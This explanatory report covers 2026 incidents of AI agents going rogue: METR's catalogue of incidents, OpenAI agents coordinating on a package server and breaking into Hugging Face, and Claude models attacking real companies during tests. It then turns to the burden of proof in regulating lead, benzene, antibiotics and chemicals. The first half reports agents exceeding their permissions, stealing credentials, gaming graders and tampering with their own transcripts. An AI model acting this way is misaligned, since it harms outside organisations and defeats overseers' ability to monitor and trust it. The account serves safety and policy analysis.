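In 2026 developers and outside investigators documented dozens of cases in which AI agents acted against the wishes of their users or developers. People can now argue from observations as well as forecasts, but some cases are stronger evidence than others. Some come from tests and others from real work, and the developer chose what to publish about most of them.

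### METR's survey of four companies

The broadest survey is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR study their most capable internal models, including the unedited chain of thought, and gave it confidential information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, in which they would run autonomously without human knowledge. It assessed what harm the agents could do, whether they might attempt it, and whether an attempt could get past the companies' safeguards.

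METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust. A company that noticed one and tried hard to shut it down would probably have succeeded. METR did not claim that the agents had started one. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled for the same study, lists 44 real incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, and METR thinks most of these 24 happened during real use. Another 18 come from METR's own tests of what models can do, and companies shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the list is a better guide to how agents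 behave in ordinary work than most safety benchmarks.

METR scored each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to stop or catch the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing or to discover it. Seven of the incidents came from Opus 4.7's own system card, which is a possible conflict of interest.

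Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught every case if the companies had applied it.

The catalogue is good evidence that agents sometimes do these things, but not of how often. METR found more than 100 successful attempts at cheating in its own tests and included only the ones it found most interesting. Nearly half the list comes from Anthropic, which could mean that its models misbehave more or just that it publishes more. The catalogue also leaves out incidents that companies missed or did not disclose, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe ones.

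### How the Hugging Face attack developed

A much larger incident began in OpenAI's training systems that May. OpenAI was training several research models as agents in sandboxes. Most of these agents were supposed to work alone, many had no internet access, and they could install software only through an internal package server called Artifactory.

On May 8, according to OpenAI's later reconstruction, the company gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required files stored on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access to open them, so OpenAI had accidentally made the task impossible. The agent kept trying and left a stray file on the package server. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. By May 26,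 some of them had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the internet access around then.

Agents took administrator control of the package server on June 26. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym. They recognised that agents were using the server to exchange messages, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the volume of agent activity crashed the server. Security staff then discovered the intrusion and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed on July 7. The leaders of the response had not understood that there was a message board or why it mattered.

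In ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of secret text, called a flag. The test's makers estimate that this is impossible in 30–40% of the tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that on the evening of July 8 an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on the rebuilt server. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

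The agents on the board organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that originated with it. Agents set up mailboxes and rules for vetoing one another's plans. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Agents also interfered with one another's work, and one set of instructions gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

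Most of this effort was pointless, because within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate their flags without exploiting the flaw, and submitting those flags would have earned full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive this grader, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

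They attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, mainly to look for clues about this grader. On July 10 an agent obtained login details for Hugging Face accounts and shared them on the board. By the next day agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and in less than 13 hours they expanded from control of part of one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

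Early on July 12, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR had identified, stopped running at the same moment. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Other agents then attacked OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had full administrator access to a research cluster.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to investigate agents on its own network, and on July 20 staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until then, at least four days after Hugging Face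 learned of the intrusion. It disclosed the connection publicly on July 21.

### What the agents wrote while they did it

The transcripts that METR studied show that many of the agents recognised they had no permission for the attack. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Early reports had suggested that the agents did not understand what they were doing. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they had not known they were hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may well have been right that the agents did not set out to do damage.

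METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for this kind of awareness. It often found agents stating that their behaviour was unintended, and never found one concluding that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave information about the grader as a reason, 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

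A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." When another agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, a third agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person into granting access). But ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did. METR's search of roughly 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

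The agents also altered the records of their own work in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. In one, a command that should have displayed the word "REAL" appeared to display "SPOOFTEST". The alterations that METR found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but it noted that better ones would have been harder to detect. The agents were trying to fool the automated grader and seldom wrote about hiding anything from people.

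OpenAI gives a different account in its technical report, which says that none of the tampering attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both accounts could be correct if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR, but METR guessed that a grader would have used transcripts like the ones it received. The difference matters because monitoring needs an intact record. None of the 44 earlier incidents involved effective tampering of this kind.

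METR's findings about motives have another weakness. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. The message counts are more reliable because they come from simpler text searches.

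### Anthropic's test intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three break-ins across six runs. Anthropic later discovered a fourth break-in. All took place in exercises where Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the exercises.

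| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of customer or business data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used credentials it had taken from a security company | Considered the possibility, then decided that it was in a simulation |
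| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, may understate the chance that Claude will attack a real company when it has the opportunity, because the review covered every run that might have had internet access, and we don't know how many did. The review also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. These contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then ran a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.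 This search found all four incidents again and no others as severe.

Anthropic also changed its interpretation. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that lets a model act as an agent). Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this at face value. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

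The change followed experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and edited the evidence in front of it. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless about the consequences and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, which Anthropic called biased reasoning. Readings of the model's activations weakly supported this conclusion.

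The same method made the internal research model look worse. In July, Anthropic had been encouraged that this model, its newest, stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. But when researchers restarted that run, the model usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck. Opus 4.7 looked somewhat better because it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This suggests that its behaviour was partly due to a mistaken assumption about what the exercise allowed.

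Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to compare other models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody can be sure how they would behave on real systems.

### Poor engineering or misaligned models

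Many people blame these incidents mainly on the companies' engineering. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that one contractor built all the tests in which Claude broke into real systems, and calls this "a problem in the evaluation supply chain". On this view, the models did roughly what the tests required, and people failed to isolate the tests from real systems.

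Much in OpenAI's case supports this view. The company had set impossible tasks, switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, and left its chain-of-thought monitors out of these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI also missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It found that running the models with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. These estimates are probably somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for.

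Others think the incidents reveal something wrong with the models. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company regarded the attack as a failure of alignment as much as of security. The best evidence for this view comes from training. In one task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways increasingly often during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack. In that run, unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

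Some later cases are also hard to explain as accidental misconfiguration. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes further incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October, from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Mythos 5 obtained an access token from a state agency's website so that it could collect data without paying the usual fee. Claude Haiku 4.5, told to carry out example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The false tip looks more like ordinary error than defiance, because filling in forms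 was close to what the model had been told to do. Avoiding the fee is closer to rogue behaviour. OpenAI had made a similar admission in September about websites run by the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Each explanation accounts for part of what happened. Broken tasks and weak supervision help explain why the attack on Hugging Face took place when it did and lasted for days. They do not explain why the agents attacked another company instead of giving up, since an impossible task is at least as good a reason to stop as to attack. Training that rewarded agents for getting around obstacles plausibly explains that choice. The engineering explanation best fits Opus 4.7, which had unclear instructions and behaved better when researchers clarified them. It fits Mythos 5 less well, and it is weaker still for agents that wrote that they lacked permission and then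 carried on.

Which of these explanations is right matters less than one might expect for whether developers should have legal duties. If the engineering was at fault, the developer had designed the tests, turned off the safeguards and received the alerts. A duty to contain and monitor powerful agents, and to act on warnings, would have addressed these failures without anyone having to know what the models were trying to do. If the models were at fault, the developer had trained them and was the only one in a position to correct them.

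The choice matters more for what those duties should cover. A company can fix a badly sealed test by sealing it properly, but a tendency acquired in training stays in the weights and can appear wherever the model runs. That would be a reason for the duties to also include examining training and testing models before release. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

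A rule based on Anthropic's July explanation might have required little more than better network settings. Six weeks later, the company had revised that explanation after experiments that required the transcripts and the models. Opacity makes a first explanation unreliable even when it is offered in good faith. Developers should therefore have to preserve the evidence and investigate, whichever explanation seems right at first.

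### Intent, ordinary products and catastrophe

The agents in the Hugging Face attack often wrote as if they had feelings and loyalties. One that discovered the message board wrote, "OH MY GOD!" Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and one accepted what another agent called "permadeath". Language models learn from human writing and can produce such sentences whether or not they experience anything, so these messages don't establish that the agents felt courage or friendship. Anthropic's change of mind about Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to establish even whether a model believed it was in a simulation.

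We can still call the behaviour rogue, because the definition does not depend on what the model felt or believed, but the evidence limits how far we can claim that the models had ambitions of their own. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond its assigned task in any of the four incidents. OpenAI reports that some of its agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began seeking access and credentials for the group. This is the closest any agent in these incidents came to pursuing a separate goal, and it still grew out of an attempt to pass a test.

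There is also little evidence that similar attacks happen in ordinary products. The research model that powered about 95% of the agents at Hugging Face was never meant for release. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but it took part without the safeguards in customers' versions. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way when nobody has asked them to carry out a cyberattack. In a security update on August 31, METR (2026) said an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

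This is only partly reassuring. METR has catalogued milder misconduct in real use. Even with a hundredfold reduction, if a model attacked infrastructure in 10% of runs without safeguards, it would still do so in 0.1% of runs with them. OpenAI measured the reduction on hacking tests, and no one has published a comparable figure for everyday work.

The incidents did real damage but were far from catastrophic. The Hugging Face attack resembled the rogue deployment that METR had worried about in the spring, since agents coordinated for days without human knowledge. But OpenAI had launched those agents itself, and their activity collapsed when their runs ended. Parts of the operation outlasted those runs. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the package server. During the clean-up, OpenAI removed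 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions leading to catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew then that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems during a test in January. The model's record in public use was still clean, but nobody discovered the break-in for seven months.

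## How much proof a regulator needs before acting

METR called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" but did not say what a government should do about a risk of that size. Regulators of fuels, chemicals and medicines have faced the same difficulty for decades, often with equally incomplete evidence. Legislatures and courts have disagreed about how much these regulators must prove before acting, and about who bears the burden of proof, meaning which side loses when nobody can establish the facts.

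### Lead in petrol

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to national regulations, decided *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* in 1976. The case concerned lead, which companies had added to petrol since 1923 to improve engine performance. By the mid-1970s about 90% of American petrol contained lead, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. Everyone agreed that high concentrations of lead in the body are poisonous, but nobody could prove that the lead from cars was making people ill.

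More research would not have settled this quickly. People also absorbed lead from food, and some children swallowed flakes of old paint. Once lead is in the blood, nobody can tell where it came from. Researchers could not find an unexposed population for comparison because lead was everywhere. The effects might take a lifetime to appear, and cars had emitted lead at that rate for 20 years at most. Giving people extra lead to speed up the research would have been unethical.

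The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA concluded that lead met this test because it posed "a significant risk of harm", particularly to city children. It ordered refiners to reduce the average lead content of petrol over five years. Refiners and makers of lead additives sued, arguing that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. A smaller panel of judges agreed, but the full court upheld the regulations by five votes to four.

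Judge J. Skelly Wright, who wrote for the majority, reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town and then leave it untouched, so by using the word "endanger" Congress must have wanted the EPA to act before anyone was hurt. He also refused to set a minimum probability of harm, because he thought "a lesser risk of a greater harm" could endanger the public just as a greater risk of a lesser harm could. In an earlier case, a mining company had dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to nearby towns. Under an unproved medical theory, swallowing the fibres caused cancer. An appeals court considered this enough to make the company stop, but allowed it a reasonable time because the risk was fairly remote.

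Wright did set a lower limit. The EPA could rely on trends, preliminary data and suspected relationships, but not on "hunches or wild guesses". It had to consider all the available evidence and give rational reasons for its conclusion.

He supported his reading by comparing two parts of the Act. Under a different section, the EPA could list an air pollutant only after finding that it actually harmed people. Once a pollutant was listed, every state had to meet national air standards on a fixed timetable, even if the technology to do so did not yet exist. Congress required only a finding of danger for changes to the recipe for petrol, which were much less disruptive. An AI law could likewise require less proof for a duty to report than for a ban.

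The manufacturers also wanted the EPA to show that lead from cars was dangerous by itself. Wright answered with an example in which air and food each add 30 micrograms of lead to every 100 grams of a person's blood. Neither amount is dangerous alone, but the total of 60 is a definite threat to health. If regulators had to consider each source in isolation, they could never control any of them. This is consistent with Casado's demand that regulators look at marginal risk, because the lead from cars takes the total to a dangerous level. But it means they should assess an added risk together with people's other exposures.

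Later research found that lead harms children at far lower levels than the court discussed, so the EPA was right to act. But one correct decision doesn't prove the standard is good, since the same standard would also allow an agency to act on some false alarms.

### The Benzene case

Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court read a different law as requiring more proof. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, at least at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the amount allowed in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had not established that 10 parts per million was dangerous. Its policy was to assume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless somebody proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could manage.

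The Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four, although the five did not agree on all the reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a "safe" workplace need not be free of risk, so OSHA had to find a significant risk before tightening a standard. He and two other justices added that OSHA had to show that such a risk was more likely than not. Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes placed the burden of proof on industry, but had not done so here.

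This standard did not require OSHA to show that a worker would probably get leukaemia. Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might consider one in a thousand significant. An agency that is 60% confident that workers face a one-in-a-thousand risk can therefore act, even though each worker will probably be unharmed. Stevens did not require scientific certainty or an exact probability, and he let OSHA use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

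OSHA might have met this standard using the industry's own figures. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to as many as 15 deaths, or a risk of 1 in 2,000 for each worker. This is half of Stevens's one-in-a-thousand example, and much closer to it than to one in a billion. OSHA instead rejected the estimate and said that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely. In 1987, after a proper risk assessment, it set the limit at 1 part per million again. The requirement to find a significant risk had delayed the limit by nine years but led OSHA to justify it better.

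Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009) criticises the Court for demanding numbers that the statute did not require. It warns that agencies will have to choose between doing nothing and "pretending more certainty than they really feel". Stevens wrote that his requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket", so the criticism somewhat overstates what he asked for. But an agency that expects a lawsuit will still want a number. An AI regulator would find it particularly difficult to produce one, because it has no record of past catastrophes to base the calculation on.

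Stevens also described a way to act on weaker evidence. An agency could set a limit at the level it could justify, and still require employers to monitor the air and offer medical tests to workers exposed to levels below that limit. The results would show whether the limit was strict enough. He thus accepted less proof for a process rule, such as monitoring, than for a substantive one, such as an exposure limit.

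### Precaution in European law

European law explicitly allows governments to act before the science is settled, under the precautionary principle. The principle usually holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. European judges have interpreted it more narrowly than its critics, who often describe it as permission to ban anything that frightens people.

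The leading case involved virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into animal feed to promote growth. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, which would leave doctors with fewer treatments. The Council of the European Union withdrew the drug's approval in 1998, although the EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, which made the drug, challenged the decision.

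The EU's Court of First Instance ruled against Pfizer in September 2002. According to *Precautionary Principle*, an analysis of the court's case law, the judges held that a risk assessment did not have to provide conclusive evidence that the risk was real. But a government could not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". It first had to assess how likely and how serious the harmful effect would be. The court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), also used the phrase "mere conjecture".

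In both *Pfizer* and *Ethyl*, the court allowed a regulator to act on incomplete evidence but not on guesswork. The standard in *Pfizer* is lower than Stevens's, because the authorities do not have to show that a significant risk is more likely than not.

After the attack on Hugging Face, the risk that AI agents will break into other companies' systems would easily satisfy the European test. The risk that a future model will permanently escape human control is a harder case. A regulator could point to a plausible mechanism and to tests in which models broke out of sandboxes, which is more than conjecture. It would then have to explain how these results apply to a much more capable system, and opacity makes that inference uncertain. If no mechanism, test or incident supported a scenario, a court following *Pfizer* should reject it as grounds for regulation.

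### Needing evidence before ordering tests

These agencies all had at least some research to interpret. US regulation of industrial chemicals shows what can happen when no research exists and the law makes it hard to obtain.

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 to prevent damage. McLean (2020), in *Three Years After*, traces the law to a 1971 report by the White House's environmental advisers, who no longer wanted the government to be limited to "repairing the damage after it has been done". They also objected to using the whole population "as a laboratory".

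The Act worked differently in practice. Before the EPA could order a company to test an existing chemical, it had to find that the available data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and many people or much of the environment might be exposed to it. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* points out that the risk finding often required the information the EPA was trying to collect. The exposure finding avoided this problem, but the EPA still had to gather exposure data and complete a formal rule.

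John Stephenson of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told a House subcommittee that a single testing rule could take two to ten years to finish (*Chemical Regulation*, 2009). Official figures show that the system produced little testing.

| Year of the report | What the GAO found |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Complete test data for six chemicals since 1976 |
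| 1991 | Test results for 22 chemicals, of which the EPA had assessed 13 |
| 2006 | Testing required for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in use when reviews began |
| 2009 | Testing required for about 200 chemicals, and limits on five existing ones |

The figures for the early years come from GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) and *Toxic Substances* (1991), and the count of 62,000 comes from Stephenson's earlier testimony, *Chemical Regulation* (2006). The EPA required tests of 200 chemicals in 33 years, or about six a year. At that pace, it would have needed roughly 10,000 years to require tests of all 62,000. Many of these chemicals were probably harmless, but nobody could tell which ones without tests.

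Companies also had little reason to test their chemicals. A test could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take more than a year. The Act required companies to report any data suggesting a substantial risk, so a company that ran no tests had less to report. About 700 new chemicals entered the market each year. Stephenson found that 85% of the notices companies filed for them contained no health or safety test data. The EPA could restrict a new chemical if it had too little information to evaluate the risk, but it seldom used this power to get more information. It usually estimated the danger by comparing the chemical with others of similar structure.

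Even good evidence of harm has not always been enough to support a ban. The EPA had long known that asbestos causes cancer, and it spent ten years preparing a rule to phase out nearly all asbestos products. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule because the court did not think the EPA had the "substantial" evidence required by the Toxic Substances Control Act. The court wanted the EPA to show that it had chosen the least burdensome way to control the risk, which meant comparing the ban with every milder alternative.

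An AI law would create the same trap if officials had to show that a model might be dangerous before they could order a test. They might be worse off than the EPA, because similar molecules often have similar effects, while a new AI model can have abilities its predecessor lacked. But only a few companies train frontier models, so a government could realistically require tests of all of these models, whereas the EPA faced tens of thousands of chemicals and a great many manufacturers.

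### No data, no market

The European Union reversed the burden of proof in 2007 with a regulation called REACH, which includes an article headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply information about its properties and effects, with more information required at higher volumes. Officials who lack data no longer have to prove that they need it, because the company cannot legally sell an unregistered chemical.

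Under REACH, companies that register a chemical mainly have to provide information about it rather than prove that it is safe. The EU collects this data on thousands of substances. It places a heavier burden on a much smaller number that it identifies as being of very high concern. A company that wants to use one of these must show that it can adequately control the risks, or that the benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists.

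By the last deadline for existing chemicals, in 2018, companies had registered about 22,000 substances. This is a hundred times the number for which the EPA had required testing by 2009, although the comparison overstates REACH's advantage because companies could often submit old studies or data on similar chemicals. German government scientists reported in 2018 that about a third of the files they checked on the highest-volume chemicals did not meet the requirements. A company that must submit data to stay on the market has a stronger incentive to submit something than to make sure it is good.

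In 2003 the European Commission estimated that the system would cost chemical companies and their customers between €2.8 billion and €5.2 billion over 11 to 15 years. Small companies had more trouble paying for studies than large ones, and some of the new tests used animals. The Commission expected health benefits worth perhaps €50 billion over 30 years, but that figure depended on assumptions about how much disease chemicals cause, which nobody knew. The EU phased in the requirements over 11 years so that companies could keep selling existing chemicals while they gathered the data. A government could not wait that long to test AI models, because developers replace them within months.

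### The American reform and its limits

Congress amended the American law in 2016 through *Public Law 114–182*, which lets the EPA order a company to produce new information when this is necessary to review a new chemical or evaluate the risk of an existing one. A summary of the bill, *Summary of Changes as of Senate Passage of H.R. 2576*, said this would end the "Catch-22" of needing evidence of risk to require testing. The EPA must also reach a positive decision on the safety of each new chemical, and it can no longer count the cost of regulation when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. But Congress did not go as far as the European approach, and the EPA cannot demand a standard minimum set of data on every chemical.

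The EPA first used its new power on a pigment called Violet 29. The resulting data led the agency to change how it analysed the pigment's health effects and people's exposure to it, according to Chemical Processing's *TSA Chemical Review* (2021). Supporters of the reform had hoped for this. But the EPA did not use the power again until January 2021, when it ordered tests of nine more chemicals. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency had missed most of its deadlines since 2016, partly because it had planned poorly for the staff it needed. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it could order more tests than its staff could interpret.

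Chemical companies complain that the standard is now too low. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, the chemist Richard Engler, speaking for an industry coalition, said the EPA finds that the vast majority of new chemicals "may present" an unreasonable risk and restricts them. Even some biodegradable products are affected, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). The complaint has some merit, since almost any chemical "may present" a risk if officials do not have to say how likely the risk is.

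Republican senators have proposed that the EPA ask whether a chemical "is not likely to present" an unreasonable risk, instead of whether it "will not present" one, according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*. A chemical that the EPA thought had a 10% chance of posing such a risk would fail the existing test but pass the new one. Senator Kevin Cramer, who supports the draft, said that the current process drives companies to "places like Europe and China". But Europe demands more data than the United States does, which suggests that companies may mind unpredictable delays more than the tests themselves.

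In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated an EPA rule that banned most uses of methylene chloride, a common solvent. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride* explains that the judges contrasted the chemicals law with the Clean Air Act and found nothing in the chemicals law that authorised "anything like a precautionary" principle. They criticised the EPA for basing one exposure limit on a study of twelve people without adequately explaining why it had set other studies aside. They also held that the EPA should have considered each use of the solvent separately and should not have assumed that workers go without protective equipment. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* (2026) describes the court's review of the science as "deep and scathing".

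In *Ethyl*, by contrast, the judges gave "great deference" to the EPA's interpretation of its own powers. In *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision the Fifth Circuit relied on, the Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes. The EPA might still win *Ethyl* today, because Wright thought the plain meaning of "endanger" supported it. But if Congress told an AI regulator to prevent "unreasonable risk" without defining the term, judges would now decide what it meant. A legislature that wants precaution therefore has to write it into the law. The agency also has to explain its choice of evidence if it relies on a small or imperfect test over the others.

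### When a rule is worth its cost

Words such as "significant" and "unreasonable" do not specify how much a government should spend to reduce a risk. In the Benzene case, Justice Lewis Powell wrote in a separate opinion that a safety standard was unlawful if its cost was wholly disproportionate to its expected benefits. A simple calculation turns this idea into a standard of proof.

Let p be the probability of a loss L if the government does nothing, and suppose that a rule costs C and would avert a share r of the loss. As with a worthwhile investigation, the expected benefit, p × r × L, has to exceed the cost. Solved for the probability, this condition becomes

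p > C / (rL)

Wright had already written that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm". If the harm, L, doubles, the necessary probability halves. In the formula, the necessary probability also rises with the cost of the rule and falls with its effectiveness.

If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a duty to test and report that averts 10% of the loss would save $100 billion if the disaster happened. If the duty costs developers $100 million, it is worthwhile when the probability of the disaster is above 0.1%. A delay to new models that costs $50 billion and averts the same share of the loss is worthwhile only above 50%. Someone who puts the probability at 5% should therefore support the duty and oppose the delay.

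These results depend heavily on r, which is often the least certain of the figures.

| Cost of the rule | If it averts 1% of the loss | If it averts 10% | If it averts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| $1 billion | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | Never worth it | 50% | 10% |

Each entry is the probability of disaster above which the rule is worth its cost. A delay that costs $50 billion and averts only 1% of a $1 trillion loss saves at most $10 billion, so it isn't worth its cost even if the disaster is certain. Supporters of a strict rule therefore have to show both that the danger is real and that the rule would work.

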